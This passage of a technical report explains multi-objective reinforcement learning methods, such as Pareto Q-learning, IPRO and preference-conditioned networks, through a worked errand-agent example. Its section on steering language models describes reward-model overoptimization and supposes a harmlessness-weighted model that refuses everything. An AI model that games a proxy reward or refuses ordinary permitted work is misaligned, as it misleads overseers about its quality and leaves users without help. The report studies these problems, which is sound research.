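The same separation lets an agent carry out the policy a person has picked. Suppose the owner picks C, worth (3, 7). The agent looks for an action whose immediate reward, plus one of the discounted vectors in its list, equals (3, 7). Opening accounts fits, since (2, 0) + (1, 7) = (3, 7). The agent opens the accounts and must then earn the remaining (1, 7), which it does by using them for appointments only. If the estimates have not settled or the environment is random, there may be no exact match, in which case the agent takes the action with the smallest total difference.

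The agent has to stick to its target. If it stayed a guest and then chose again among the undominated options, it could pick (2, 0) and end up with E, which B dominates.

A learning agent also has to decide what to try next, and with sets there is no single highest estimate. Van Moffaert and Nowé tested three rules. Under the first, the agent prefers the action whose set has the largest hypervolume, which is the size of the region of value vectors that the set dominates, measured from a chosen reference point. Measured from (0, 0), the set A, B, C and D has a hypervolume of 46, of which B covers 40 and C adds 6. A and D add nothing because each scores 0 on one objective. Measured from (−1, −1), they do count, and the total is 67. Under the second rule, the agent prefers the action with the most undominated vectors, and under the third it picks at random among the actions that have at least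 one undominated vector.

In a test with random movements on a grid, the random rule did best in the long run. The other two rules kept ranking incomparable options, so the agent neglected some of them and its estimates for those became outdated. A system meant to leave the choice of values to a person can therefore still favour some of them during training.

The best-known test is Deep Sea Treasure, where a submarine trades time against the value of the treasure it finds. Ten policies are Pareto-optimal, and the front curves inward. Van Moffaert and Nowé gave a weighted-sum learner ten evenly spaced weight vectors. This learner found two policies, one that reaches a treasure worth 1 in one step and one that reaches a treasure worth 124 in nineteen. Pareto Q-learning with the random rule learned more slowly at first but eventually found all ten.

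Pareto Q-learning has a weaker guarantee than convex hull value iteration. Van Moffaert and Nowé argue that its estimates should converge because White's pruning and the average rewards both converge, but they give no formal proof. The method also handles only tasks that end.

Ruiz-Montiel, Mandow and Pérez-de-la-Cruz (2017), in *A Temporal Difference Method for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, instead solve the matching problem by storing, with each vector, links to the vectors in later states from which it was computed. When a new vector appears in a later state, the program creates a corresponding vector in the earlier state, and when a vector is removed, the program removes the corresponding one too. This method doesn't need transition frequencies. To carry out a policy, the agent follows the links from the vector that the owner picked at the start. If a link is missing, training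 was not finished, and a person or a rule has to choose again partway through.

### Solving one weighted problem at a time

Outer-loop methods are easier to build because they can use any good single-objective solver. The simplest version tries a grid of weights. For the errand agent, the eleven weights 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 return policies A, B and D, but the owner can't tell whether a weight between two grid points would return another policy. *Computing Convex Coverage Sets for Faster Multi-objective Coordination* (Roijers, Whiteson and Oliehoek, 2015) removes this uncertainty with optimistic linear support, which always tries the weight vector at which a new policy could bring the largest improvement.

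To find it, we can plot each policy's score against w, the weight on hours. Each plot is a straight line. A scores 10w, B scores 5 + 3w and D scores 10 − 10w. The best possible score at each weight is the upper edge of all the lines, including those of policies we haven't found. This edge is always convex, meaning that between any two of its points it lies on or below the straight line joining them. So once a solver has found the best scores at two weights, the line joining those two points is an upper limit on the best score at every weight in between.

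The policies found so far also give us a floor, the best score any of them achieves at each weight. The gap between ceiling and floor is greatest at a corner weight, where two known policies tie for the best score, so the method only has to check corner weights.

| Call | Weight on hours | Floor before the call | Ceiling | Best score | Policy found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none | none | 10 | A |
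| 2 | 0 | 0 | none | 10 | D |
| 3 | 1/2 | 5 | 10 | 6.5 | B |
| 4 | 5/13 | 6.15 | 7.31 | 6.15 | Nothing new |
| 5 | 5/7 | 7.14 | 8 | 7.14 | Nothing new |

The first two calls optimize each objective alone and find A and D. These tie at a weight of 1/2, where both score 5 but the upper bound is 10, so the third call uses that weight and finds B. B ties with D at a weight of 5/13 and with A at 5/7. The possible gain is about 1.15 at 5/13 and 0.86 at 5/7, so the fourth call uses 5/13 and the fifth uses 5/7.

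Neither call finds anything better, so B has the best possible score at both 5/13 and 5/7. Between those weights, the best score can't rise above the straight line joining B's two scores. B's own score follows that line, so B is the best choice at every weight between them. By the same reasoning, D is best below 5/13 and A is best above 5/7. Five calls were enough to show that A, B and D form a complete convex coverage set.

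If each call takes a lot of computation, the owner can stop early and still know the most she could be missing. After three calls, the largest remaining gap is 15/13, so no undiscovered policy can beat the best of A, B and D by more than that (about 1.15) at any weight.

Roijers and colleagues developed optimistic linear support for problems in which many agents each make one decision, such as which nearby mine each of a mining company's vans should go to. On these problems, it was faster than an inner-loop method they also designed, as long as the number of objectives was small or moderate. Allowing a small error reduced the run time by further orders of magnitude. To use the method for the sequential tasks in this report, we only have to replace their solver with one such as value iteration. The proof assumes that the solver finds the true optimum each time. If it doesn't, the method can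 stop searching a range of weights in which a better policy exists.

### Reaching policies that no weighting selects

Optimistic linear support can never return C. *Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) introduces Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO), which keeps the outer loop but changes the problem given to the solver. In each round, IPRO passes a reference point to a Pareto oracle, which is any procedure that looks for a policy with a higher value than the reference point on every objective. The oracle either returns such a policy that no other policy beats on every objective at once, or reports that no policy lies above the reference point.

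Either answer rules out part of the space of value vectors. If the oracle returns a policy, the vectors that policy dominates are no longer of interest. No policy can be better than it on all objectives, or the oracle would have returned that one instead. If the oracle finds nothing, no policy has a value vector above the reference point. The undiscovered part of the Pareto front must lie in the remaining space.

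For the errand agent, IPRO first maximises each objective alone, which gives A and D. It also minimises each alone, which gives the corner (0, 0). All undominated policies lie in the box from (0, 0) to (10, 10).

| Reference point | Answer | Regions still open | Furthest a missing policy could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | B | (0, 5) to (8, 10); (8, 0) to (10, 5) | 5 |
| (0, 5) | C | (0, 7) to (3, 10); (3, 5) to (8, 7); (8, 0) to (10, 5) | 3 |
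| (3, 5) | None | (0, 7) to (3, 10); (8, 0) to (10, 5) | 3 |
| (8, 0) | None | (0, 7) to (3, 10) | 3 |
| (0, 7) | None | None | 0 |

With two objectives, the open regions are always separate rectangles, and the method searches the largest first. After the first answer, the rectangle above and to the left of B has an area of 40 and the one below and to the right has an area of 10, so the next reference point is (0, 5). Only C has more than 0 hours and more than 5 points of privacy, so the oracle returns C. Three failed searches then rule out the remaining rectangles.

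The last column limits how far any missing policy can be from the nearest known one, measured on whichever objective has the larger difference. The limit is calculated from the upper corners of the open regions, since no missing policy can lie beyond them. After the first query, C is missing and is 3 away from D, the nearest known policy, which is within the limit of 5. An owner who doesn't care about differences of 3 hours or 3 points could stop after the second query.

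There are two ways to build an oracle. One adapts the Chebyshev function from the previous section. It measures how far a policy exceeds the reference point on each objective, divides by the range of that objective, and scores the policy by the smallest result. For the reference point (0, 5), C exceeds it by 3 hours and 2 points, which gives 0.3 and 0.2, so C scores 0.2. B and D score 0 and the others score below 0, so the oracle returns C. Adding a small bonus for the sum of the results breaks ties in favour of undominated policies, though it can also make the solver return a policy from outside the target region.

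The other way is to solve a constrained problem, in which the solver maximises the sum of the rewards while ensuring that each objective reaches a minimum. For example, the owner from the first section could require at least 6 points of privacy.

Röpke and colleagues prove that, with a correct oracle, IPRO needs only a finite number of queries to come within any chosen tolerance of the whole front. With a tolerance of zero, it converges to the exact front in the limit. The result holds for random transitions and any number of objectives, though the number of queries can grow exponentially with the number of objectives. A correct oracle is a demanding requirement, because finding a policy that beats a given reference point is NP-hard if the agent may use memory but not chance. No known method does this quickly in every case.

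In their experiments, Röpke and colleagues therefore used neural networks as imperfect oracles. If a later answer contradicts an earlier one, the program goes back to correct its record and reuses whatever is still valid. This fixes the mistakes the program detects, but the proof no longer applies to the result.

The experiments compared three versions of IPRO, built on the standard learning algorithms PPO, A2C and DQN, with three existing methods. Pareto Conditioned Networks is designed for environments without randomness, and GPI-LS and Envelope Q-learning handle weighted sums of the objectives. The figures show how far the worst missed policy was from the set each method found, so lower is better.

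| Method | Deep Sea Treasure (2 objectives) | Minecart (3 objectives) | MO-Reacher (4 objectives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPRO with PPO | 0.0 | 0.66 | 5.75 |
| IPRO with A2C | 0.2 | 0.54 | 2.84 |
| IPRO with DQN | 0.0 | 1.11 | 15.02 |
| Pareto Conditioned Networks | 0.0 | 0.67 | 18.95 |
| GPI-LS | 5.2 | 0.42 | 8.5 |
| Envelope Q-learning | 28.6 | 0.42 | 11.41 |

The two weighted-sum methods did best on Minecart, a random environment designed to have a convex front, which suits them. On Deep Sea Treasure they missed the policies where the front curves inward. IPRO's main attraction is that it doesn't require knowing the shape of the front beforehand, and with PPO or A2C it did reasonably well on all three environments. The DQN version was the worst of the six methods on Minecart, so IPRO's performance depends heavily on the oracle. IPRO also needed more training data because it learns one policy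 per query, while the others learn many at once. Röpke and colleagues estimated the true front by combining everything that any method found, so a policy that all six missed would not show up as an error.

### Moving from policy to neighbouring policy

Optimistic linear support and IPRO both solve a new problem in every round. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) presents an algorithm that solves only one problem and then moves along the front from policy to policy.

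When policies can choose actions at random, the value vectors of all policies fill a solid shape with flat sides, with deterministic policies at its corners. The main theorem is that the policies at two corners joined by an edge almost always differ in only one state. Exceptions have probability zero if the transition probabilities and rewards are drawn at random.

The two policies at the ends of an edge almost always differ in only one state, because any point on the edge has to come from a blend of them. In each state, a blend follows one policy's action with probability p and the other's with probability 1 − p. If the policies differ in one state, the value vectors of the blends trace a straight line as p changes. If they differ in two or more, the vectors almost always trace a curve, which can't be an edge.

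So to find a policy's neighbours on the front, it is enough to change one action in one state at a time. With 8 states and 7 actions, that means checking 8 × 6 = 48 policies instead of 5.8 million. The search works as follows:

1. Pick any positive weights, solve that single-objective problem, and put the resulting policy in a queue.
2. Take a policy from the queue and compute the value vector of every policy that differs from it in one state. Drop the dominated ones.
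3. Build the convex hull of the policy and the remaining neighbours. Keep the edges and faces that touch the policy and are optimal for some set of strictly positive weights.
4. Add the new corners of those edges and faces to the queue, and return to step 2 until the queue is empty.

Suppose the search for the errand agent starts at A. Changing what the agent does with its accounts gives B or C, and changing the first decision gives D. Of the edges from A, only the one to B lies on the Pareto front. From B, the search finds the edge to D, which passes above C. From D it finds nothing new, so it ends with A, B and D and the edges from A to B and from B to D.

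The word "exact" in the paper's title therefore applies only if the owner accepts randomness, since the computed set is otherwise still missing C.

Li and colleagues assume that the task has a positive probability of starting in each state. Without this assumption, the search could miss D in the errand example. A policy also specifies what the agent would do in states it never reaches. B opens accounts, so what it would do as a guest doesn't affect its value. If it would fill in every form in full as a guest, changing its first decision gives E instead of D. If the month sometimes started with the agent already a guest, that part of the policy would affect its value, and the search would settle on the better plan.

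With two objectives, joining neighbouring corners with straight lines gives the whole front. With three, this isn't enough, because the front can consist of flat faces with single edges sticking out from them. Li and colleagues found this even in a problem with 4 states and 3 actions, where one corner on the front belonged to no face on the front. A list of corners doesn't show which edges are on the front, so the search has to check faces and edges separately.

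They compared running times on problems with 5 or 8 states. With three objectives and 5 to 7 actions, they compared their method with evaluating every deterministic policy and computing the hull of the undominated ones. The running time of that approach grew exponentially with the number of actions, while theirs stayed manageable and their method found every face of the true front. With four objectives, they compared it with optimistic linear support at finding only the corners. Both were quick on the smallest problems, but optimistic linear support slowed down much more as states and actions were added. This fits how the methods work, since optimistic linear support solves a planning problem for each corner, while the new search only evaluates neighbours. However, the problems were tiny. In a problem with a million states and 7 actions, each policy would have 6 million neighbours to evaluate.

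### Choosing among the methods

An owner who might want C has to use Pareto Q-learning or IPRO. The other methods are enough if she chooses by a weighted sum or accepts random choices.

| Method | What it needs | What it returns | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex hull value iteration | Known probabilities and rewards, finitely many states | Convex coverage set | Proved for any number of objectives |
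| Pareto Q-learning | Trial and error in a task that ends | Pareto coverage set of deterministic policies, including those with memory | Argued but not proved; tested on two and three objectives |
| Optimistic linear support | An exact single-objective solver | Convex coverage set | Proved, with a known maximum error if stopped early |
| IPRO | A Pareto oracle for the kind of policy the owner accepts | Pareto front for that kind of policy | Proved up to a chosen tolerance if the oracle is correct |
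| Exact front search | Known probabilities and rewards, finitely many states, any of them a possible start | Pareto front including random policies | Exact for almost all problems |

All of these methods work with random transitions, but convex hull value iteration and Pareto Q-learning store a set of vectors for every pair of state and action. A robot arm that can move to any angle has infinitely many states, so for tasks like that researchers replace the stored sets with neural networks.

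## How can one neural network stand in for the whole set?

We could train a separate network for each policy in the coverage set, but that would repeat most of the work. An errand agent that counts hours at 0.6 has to learn the same booking sites and the same forms as one that counts them at 0.5. A preference-conditioned policy is a single network that takes the weight vector as an extra input, alongside the state, and changes its behaviour accordingly:

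π(a | s, w) = the probability of action a in state s for an owner with weights w

The owner gets a different policy by entering different numbers, though somebody has to supply those numbers whenever the agent runs.

To train the network, a program usually draws a random weight vector at the start of each practice run, and the agent acts on it until the run ends. The program records each step as a state, an action, a list of rewards and the next state. Each record is valid under any weights, so the program can reuse the same step to train the network under other weights. A month with rewards of (10, 0) is a good result at a weight of 0.9 on hours and a poor one at 0.1, and the network can learn from both.

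### Three early designs

Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, had in mind a virtual assistant whose users sometimes want a short answer and sometimes a thorough one. Their method, envelope Q-learning, trains a network to predict a value vector Q(s, a, w) for each state, action and weight vector. Each update moves the prediction towards

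r + γ Q(s′, a*, w*), where a* and w* give the highest w · Q(s′, a′, w′) over all a′ and w′

A method that Axel Abels and colleagues published the same year searched only over actions, with w′ fixed at w. Suppose the errand agent's network still predicts (10, 0) for opening accounts when the weights are equal, but the agent has found that opening accounts can lead to (8, 5) while training with a weight of 0.3 on hours. At equal weights, (10, 0) scores 5 and (8, 5) scores 6.5. The older update would keep using (10, 0) until the agent rediscovered (8, 5) under equal weights, while the envelope update uses (8, 5) immediately. Yang and colleagues proved that repeating the envelope update converges to the best utility for every weight vector, and reported about twice the average utility of the older update on the video game Super Mario Bros. The proof applies to exact values, not to a network's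 approximations, and the method finds only policies that are optimal for some weighted sum.

A second method, generalized policy improvement, combines policies that the agent already has. For each available action, the agent estimates how well it would do if it took that action and then followed whichever known policy is best for the current weights. It takes the action with the highest estimate. Suppose the agent knows only A and D, and the weight on hours is 0.6. A scores 6 and D scores 4, so the agent opens accounts, as A would. It then compares the three ways of using them, and sharing only what each shop needs scores 5.6, against 4.8 for sharing the full file. The result is policy B, which the agent had never trained on. If the value estimates are correct, the combined policy is never worse than the best known one. Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues used this method in *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective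 Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023) to decide what to train next. Their program picks the corner weight where combining policies is expected to gain the most.

*Pareto Conditioned Networks* (Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé, 2022) drops the weights. The owner instead enters the value vector she wants and the number of steps the agent may take to earn it. After each practice run, the program records, for each step, the action, the rewards that followed and the number of steps left. The network then learns to predict the action that goes with a given result, as an image classifier learns to label the animal in a photograph. If the owner asks for (3, 7) in two steps, the agent subtracts each reward from that target, as in Pareto Q-learning, and carries out policy C, which envelope Q-learning can't return. But the owner has to know what results are possible, because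 no training example shows how to earn an impossible one such as (10, 10). The method also works best in environments without randomness, because a lucky run teaches the network that its actions lead to a good result.

### One answer for each weight vector

Weighted sums are awkward for a network whose behaviour must change with the weights. The errand agent's best policy jumps from D to B as the weight on hours passes 5/13. At that weight, every random mixture of the two is equally good, so the network has no single best policy to learn.

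Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, avoid this by changing the utility function. They start from the Chebyshev function in the second section (the field usually spells it Tchebycheff), which scores a policy by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. The ideal point I is at least as high as any achievable value on every objective. The smooth version replaces the maximum with a formula that changes gradually:

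u(v, w) = −τ log Σᵢ exp( wᵢ (Iᵢ − vᵢ) / τ )

The smoothing parameter τ sets how closely the formula follows the true maximum. A lower penalty −u is better. With the ideal point at (10, 10) and weights of 0.3 on hours and 0.7 on privacy, the three best policies have the following penalties.

| Smoothing τ | B | C | D | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.50 | 2.17 | 3.00 | C |
| 1 | 3.55 | 2.79 | 3.05 | C |
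| 2 | 3.92 | 3.49 | 3.40 | D |
| 5 | 5.72 | 5.57 | 5.19 | D |

As τ grows, the function behaves more like a weighted sum, which would also choose D at these weights. Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, describe the trade-off for robots. With too little smoothing, nearly all of the training signal comes from whichever objective is furthest behind, and the signal jumps when a different objective falls furthest behind. With too much smoothing, the robot can't reach policies where the front curves inward. Their algorithm reduces the smoothing during training while the objectives pull the network in similar directions and increases it when they conflict. It trains one policy for one set of weights, so it doesn't produce a coverage set.

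Kubo and colleagues assume finitely many states and actions and let the agent randomize its choice of actions, so the achievable value vectors form a convex shape with flat sides, as in the exact front search. Under these conditions, they prove that each positive weight vector has exactly one best value vector, that this vector is Pareto-optimal, and that every Pareto-optimal vector is best for some weights.

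Only one vector can be best. If two different vectors were both best, the point halfway between them would also be achievable, because the set is convex. The smooth function would give that midpoint a higher utility than either end, so neither end would be best. The one exception is when every weighted shortfall differs by the same amount between the two vectors, but then one vector is higher on every objective, so they could not both be best.

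They also prove that the best vector J(w) moves continuously with the weights. As long as every weight is at least some fixed δ above zero, there is a constant K with

‖J(w) − J(w′)‖ ≤ K ‖w − w′‖

For the errand agent with τ = 0.1, raising the weight on hours from 0.38 to 0.39 moves the result from about (4.95, 6.91) to (5.06, 6.84), both mixtures of B and D. With a weighted sum, the result jumps by 8 hours over the same interval. Small enough steps in the weights therefore bring the τ = 0.1 results arbitrarily close to every point on the front.

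But the weights no longer mean what they meant in a weighted sum. Equal weights used to return B, worth (8, 5), and now they return about (6.2, 6.1). The policy an owner gets when she says she values both objectives equally also depends on the ideal point the designers set. If they set the ideal for privacy at 12 instead of 10, the same equal weights give about (5.0, 6.9).

### The mirror-descent update

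It remains to find the best vector for given weights. The utility function isn't a weighted sum, so we can't apply it to each step's rewards. Kubo and colleagues describe a policy instead by how much of its time, with later steps discounted, it spends on each action in each state. They write this share as μ(s, a). The value vector is then a plain sum:

J = (1 / (1 − γ)) Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a)

Maximising a concave function of this sum over a convex set has no false peaks, so an algorithm that keeps climbing will reach the top. Theirs, Concave Mirror Descent Policy Iteration (CMDPI), repeats four steps:

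1. Compute the value vector of the current policy πₖ.
2. Compute how much a small gain on each objective would currently add to the utility. These numbers, gₖ, are temporary weights, largest for objectives that are far behind.
3. Turn the rewards into a single reward with those weights, rₖ = gₖ · r.
4. Find the policy that earns the most of this reward, minus a penalty for moving away from πₖ.

The last step has an exact solution. If Q(s, a) is the value of action a under the single reward, including the penalty on later steps, then

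πₖ₊₁(a | s) ∝ πₖ(a | s) exp( Q(s, a) / α )

Each action becomes more or less likely depending on its value, and α sets how fast.

The errand agent shows why the penalty matters. With equal weights and τ = 1, if the agent starts with D, hours are far behind, so the temporary weights are about 0.497 on hours and 0.003 on privacy, and the best response is A. That leaves privacy far behind, so the best response is D again. Without a penalty, the algorithm would switch between A and D forever and never reach the mixture of B and D that maximizes the utility function. The penalty makes it move a little at a time, so it settles.

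After k rounds, the remaining gap in utility is at most a constant divided by k. The constant contains

L = w_max² R² / ( 4 τ (1 − γ)⁴ )

where w_max is the largest weight and R is the largest total size of one step's rewards. For equal weights, R = 1, τ = 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, L is about 62 million, so in the worst case the guarantee says little until the algorithm has run for tens of millions of rounds. Less smoothing makes the function more accurate and the guarantee weaker. In practice the researchers treat the penalty's strength as a setting to tune.

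They also prove that if the starting policy changes continuously with the weights, the policy still does so after any finite number of rounds. This is the reason to expect that one network can represent all the policies, but the proof covers policies stored as tables of states, not networks. The network versions also depart from the theory by computing the temporary weights from the predicted value at each state instead of the value of the whole policy.

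### Two scores for a set

To compare methods, researchers need to score whole sets of policies. The first of the two usual scores is hypervolume. For a set F of value vectors and a reference point y₀,

HV(F) = the volume of all y with y₀ ≤ y ≤ v for some v in F

The second is expected utility. It imagines many owners with different weights, gives each the policy in the set that she likes best, and averages the results:

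EU(F) = average over w of ( max over v in F of w · v )

Here are both for the errand agent, assuming that every weight on hours from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

| Set | Hypervolume from (0, 0) | Hypervolume from (−1, −1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 46 | 67 | 7.75 |
| Without A | 46 | 65 | 7.46 |
| Without B | 21 | 42 | 7.50 |
| Without C | 40 | 61 | 7.75 |
| Without D | 46 | 64 | 7.07 |

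Removing A or D doesn't change the hypervolume measured from (0, 0). But removing D lowers expected utility the most, because owners who care mainly about privacy then have to settle for C. Removing B more than halves the hypervolume but lowers expected utility only a little. C adds to the hypervolume of the full set but not to its expected utility, because no owner whose utility is a weighted sum would choose it over both B and D. C would add some expected utility if the average were over Chebyshev utilities, but the usual version uses weighted sums.

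Reymond and colleagues point out that a change in hypervolume is hard to interpret and need not match a change in what users get. With many objectives, one extra policy near an extreme can change the hypervolume enormously. Researchers also have to choose the reference point. Kubo and colleagues set it at the worst result that any method produced on each objective, so one method's failures affect the other methods' scores.

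### Results on eight tasks

Kubo and colleagues tested two versions of their network, CMDPI and PCSAC. CMDPI keeps the penalty for moving away from the previous policy. PCSAC, the simpler version, uses the smooth utility function but pulls the policy towards uniformly random behaviour instead. They compared both with three other preference-conditioned networks and with C-MORL, which trains separate policies. The eight test tasks have two to six objectives and come from MO-Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated problems. They include two versions of Deep Sea Treasure, a lunar lander and a mining cart. Each method trained for two million steps, with eight runs per task. The table gives average ranks among the six methods, where 1 is best.

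| Method | Rank by hypervolume | Rank by expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| CMDPI | 1.75 | 3.12 |
| PCSAC | 3.00 | 3.50 |
| PreCo | 3.75 | 3.38 |
| C-MORL | 4.12 | 3.62 |
| CAPQL | 4.12 | 3.50 |
| Weighted sum | 4.25 | 3.88 |

CMDPI has a clear lead on hypervolume but not on expected utility, since six equally good methods would all have an average rank of 3.5, and the margins of error of about half a rank overlap. CMDPI had the best hypervolume on three of the eight tasks and the best expected utility on only one, the version of Deep Sea Treasure whose front curves inward.

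On the lunar lander, hypervolume and expected utility rank the methods differently. The weighted-sum network had a hypervolume near zero but an expected utility of 12.1, close to the best. PCSAC had the highest hypervolume but an expected utility of −1.1. CMDPI had the lowest expected utility, −8.6. A team that looked only at hypervolume would recommend PCSAC, even though users would on average be better off with the older weighted-sum network.

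Further tests on robot-control tasks with continuous movements used only PCSAC, because the full update is hard to run stably there. Among methods that learn purely from practice, PCSAC tied with a method called COLA for the best average rank on hypervolume. Among those that also learn a model of the environment, its average rank was 1.25 on both scores, against 1.75 for the same system with a weighted sum.

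### Learning from recordings

All of these networks learn by practising, but FP2, the system that Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) present in *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, learns from recordings. It trains on D4MORL, a collection of 1.8 million recorded runs by simulated robots in six environments. Each run comes with the weight vector that the robot was acting on. Like an image generator, FP2 starts from random noise and turns it, in small steps, into a short sequence of states and actions that suits the weights it receives.

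FP2 trains in three stages. It first learns from 70 per cent of the recorded runs, good and bad, with some ranges of weights missing. It then trains on the best of these, which are the runs that no other run dominates and those dominated only by runs in that first group. Finally, it can adapt to new weights or a new robot with 1,000 further training steps on a small amount of data.

FP2 had a higher hypervolume than MODULI, the strongest earlier method of this type, on eleven of the twelve tests with missing weights. Most gains were small, with a median of 0.98 per cent across 36 comparisons. Hypervolume has little room to grow here because the quality of the recordings limits a network trained on them. The clear exception was a hopping robot with three objectives, where FP2 gained about 21 per cent in one test. FP2's results were also much more evenly spread along the front.

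The paper also scores whether each weight vector produces the matching behaviour, which the two usual scores don't measure. On one two-objective hopper test, the first stage alone had a match score of 0.92 out of 1 and a hypervolume of 2.01. After the second stage, the hypervolume rose to 2.08, but the match score fell to 0.56. An owner who adjusts the weights to choose a behaviour may prefer the first version, because a set can contain all the right policies and still return the wrong one for the weights she chose.

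FP2 also accepts written requests such as "run aggressively". Removing the text input hardly changed the hypervolume except on the three-objective hopper, while removing the numbers lowered it on all six robots. This is unsurprising, since a program writes the text from the numbers using fixed templates.

When the researchers trained on five robots and adapted to the sixth, FP2 did better than both MODULI and a network trained from scratch. They acknowledge that they haven't determined whether the network learned something general about trade-offs or only how simulated robots move.

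### When the environment changes

Networks also struggle with changes smaller than a new robot. Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025), in *On Generalization Across Environments in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, trained eight multi-objective methods on environments whose details, such as friction or the layout of a maze, changed after every practice run. They then measured each method's hypervolume in test environments as a share of the best known for that environment, so a score of 1 means the method matched that best.

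| Domain | Best method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | GPI-LS | 0.66 |
| Hopping robot | MORL/D SB+PSA | 0.56 |
| Humanoid robot | MORL/D SB | 0.41 |
| Maze with lava | MORL/D SB | 0.37 |
| Running robot | MORL/D SB+PSA | 0.28 |
| Super Mario Bros. | GPI-LS | 0.07 |

GPI-LS is Alegre and colleagues' method, and the MORL/D methods train a population of policies. All the methods scored close to zero on a Mario level left out of training, although its graphics resemble those of three other levels. In the maze, the trained agent wandered at random and sometimes reached its goals by chance.

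Teoh and colleagues rescale each objective so that the best front runs from 0 to 1, and measure hypervolume from (0, 0). With two objectives, the policies at the ends of the front then add nothing to the hypervolume, as with A and D, so an agent that lost only those two would still score 1. This doesn't explain the low scores above, but it means that a high score wouldn't show that the agent had kept the whole front.

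The set still had an advantage over a single policy. The usual reward for the hopping robot combines forward speed, effort and staying upright into one number. Several of the multi-objective methods produced policies that earned more of this reward than an agent trained on it directly, even though the researchers gave that agent as many attempts as there were policies to choose from. In the standard environment, the best policy put a high weight on speed. On a slippery floor, the best one put more weight on keeping the body upright. An owner with the same goal may therefore need different weights on different floors.

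### Steering language models

Language models have no built-in reward signal, so developers usually infer one from people's comparisons of answers and store it in a second network, the reward model. They then train the language model to score well on the reward model. With several objectives, such as being helpful and avoiding harm, they can train a reward model for each, but retraining a large language model for every weight vector would cost far too much.

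Ramé and colleagues, in *Rewarded Soups* (2023), fine-tune one copy of the model on each reward and then average the copies' parameters, the internal numbers that determine what a network does:

θ(w) = w₁ θ₁ + w₂ θ₂ + …

Two rewards need two training runs, after which any weighting of them is available without further training. Averaging two unrelated networks normally produces nonsense, but it works here because the copies start from the same trained model and stay close enough to each other that the models in between also work. Ramé and colleagues found this on tasks from summarising text to making a simulated robot walk. Choosing between A and D by coin flip gives (5, 5) on average, but a model made by averaging the two equally might do as well as B or worse than the coin flip, and there is no theorem for predicting which.

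Later methods take the preferences as an input. *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) puts reward scores in the prompt during training, so that a user can later ask for an answer with particular scores, much as the owner asks a Pareto Conditioned Network for (3, 7). The paper reports using about 10 per cent of the computing time of multi-objective reinforcement learning. *PARM* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) leaves the large model unchanged and trains one small reward model that takes a weight vector and adjusts the choice of each next word. Because the small model can steer a much larger one, developers can apply preference weights to a model they lack the resources to retrain.

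All of these depend on the reward models being right. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they trained a language model harder against a small reward model, its score from that model kept rising, while its score from the large one rose and then fell. This problem is worst at the ends of the front, where training pushes hardest on a single reward. If a harmlessness reward model scores every refusal highly, the policy with the most weight on harmlessness may refuse everything, and a front drawn from the same reward models would still show it as the safest policy.

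## How large does the set get, and what does it cost?

The errand agent's set stayed small because the agent made only two decisions each month. In White's one-state problem, the number of undominated schedules doubled with every step, and the same can happen with a longer list of errands.

Suppose an agent works through ten jobs, numbered 0 to 9, and can do each one quickly or discreetly. Doing job i quickly earns (2ⁱ, 0), or 2ⁱ minutes saved and no privacy kept. Doing it discreetly earns (0, 2ⁱ). *Multi-Objective Dynamic Programming with Limited Precision* (Mandow, Pérez de la Cruz and Pozas, 2020) uses this construction to show how large the set can get. Every whole number from 0 to 1,023 is a sum of these powers of two in exactly one way, so the 1,024 ways of handling the jobs give 1,024 different totals. Minutes and privacy always add up to 1,023, so saving more minutes means keeping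 less privacy, and no plan dominates another. A Pareto coverage set therefore needs all 1,024 policies. With n jobs it needs 2ⁿ, which is over a billion for n = 30.

A convex coverage set needs two. If w is the weight on minutes, a plan that saves x minutes scores

w·x + (1 − w)(1,023 − x)

The score is a straight line in x, so it is always highest at one of the ends. The agent should do every job quickly if w is above one half and every job discreetly if w is below. At exactly one half, all 1,024 plans tie.

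Whether the set needs 2 policies or 1,024 depends on how we assume the owner chooses. If she uses a weighted sum, she doesn't need the other 1,022. If she wants at least 700 minutes and then as much privacy as possible, her best plan is (700, 323), but the only policy in the smaller set that meets her minimum is (1,023, 0). A weighted coin flip between the two extremes would match her plan only on average.

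She might instead accept a small loss. Ten plans are then enough, saving 93, 186, 279 and so on up to 930 minutes. For any of the 1,024 plans, one of these ten has at least ten elevenths of its minutes and ten elevenths of its privacy. Ten plans are also enough for twenty jobs, where the full set has over a million. Accepting this loss shrinks the set almost as much as assuming weighted sums does, and it lets her utility function have any shape. But it fails an owner with hard limits. If she needs 700 minutes and 300 points of privacy, the plan (700, 323) meets both limits, but none of the ten does.

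### When the set stays small

Mandow and colleagues also prove that the set stays manageable under four conditions. The task must end within a fixed number of steps d, the rewards must be whole numbers within a fixed range R, every action must have a predictable result, and there must be no discounting. With q objectives, there are then at most

(R·d + 1)^(q−1)

undominated value vectors. The exponent is q − 1 because, once we fix the totals on all the other objectives, only the highest total on the last one can be undominated. If the errand agent's ten jobs were each worth one minute or one point, there would still be 1,024 ways to do them but only 11 different totals.

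The count can become exponential again if we drop any of the conditions. A discount factor of one half makes ten equal jobs worth 1, ½, ¼ and so on, which is the doubling construction in reverse. A 50% chance that the month ends after each job has the same effect. If the task can also go on indefinitely, the front can be infinite, as in White's example.

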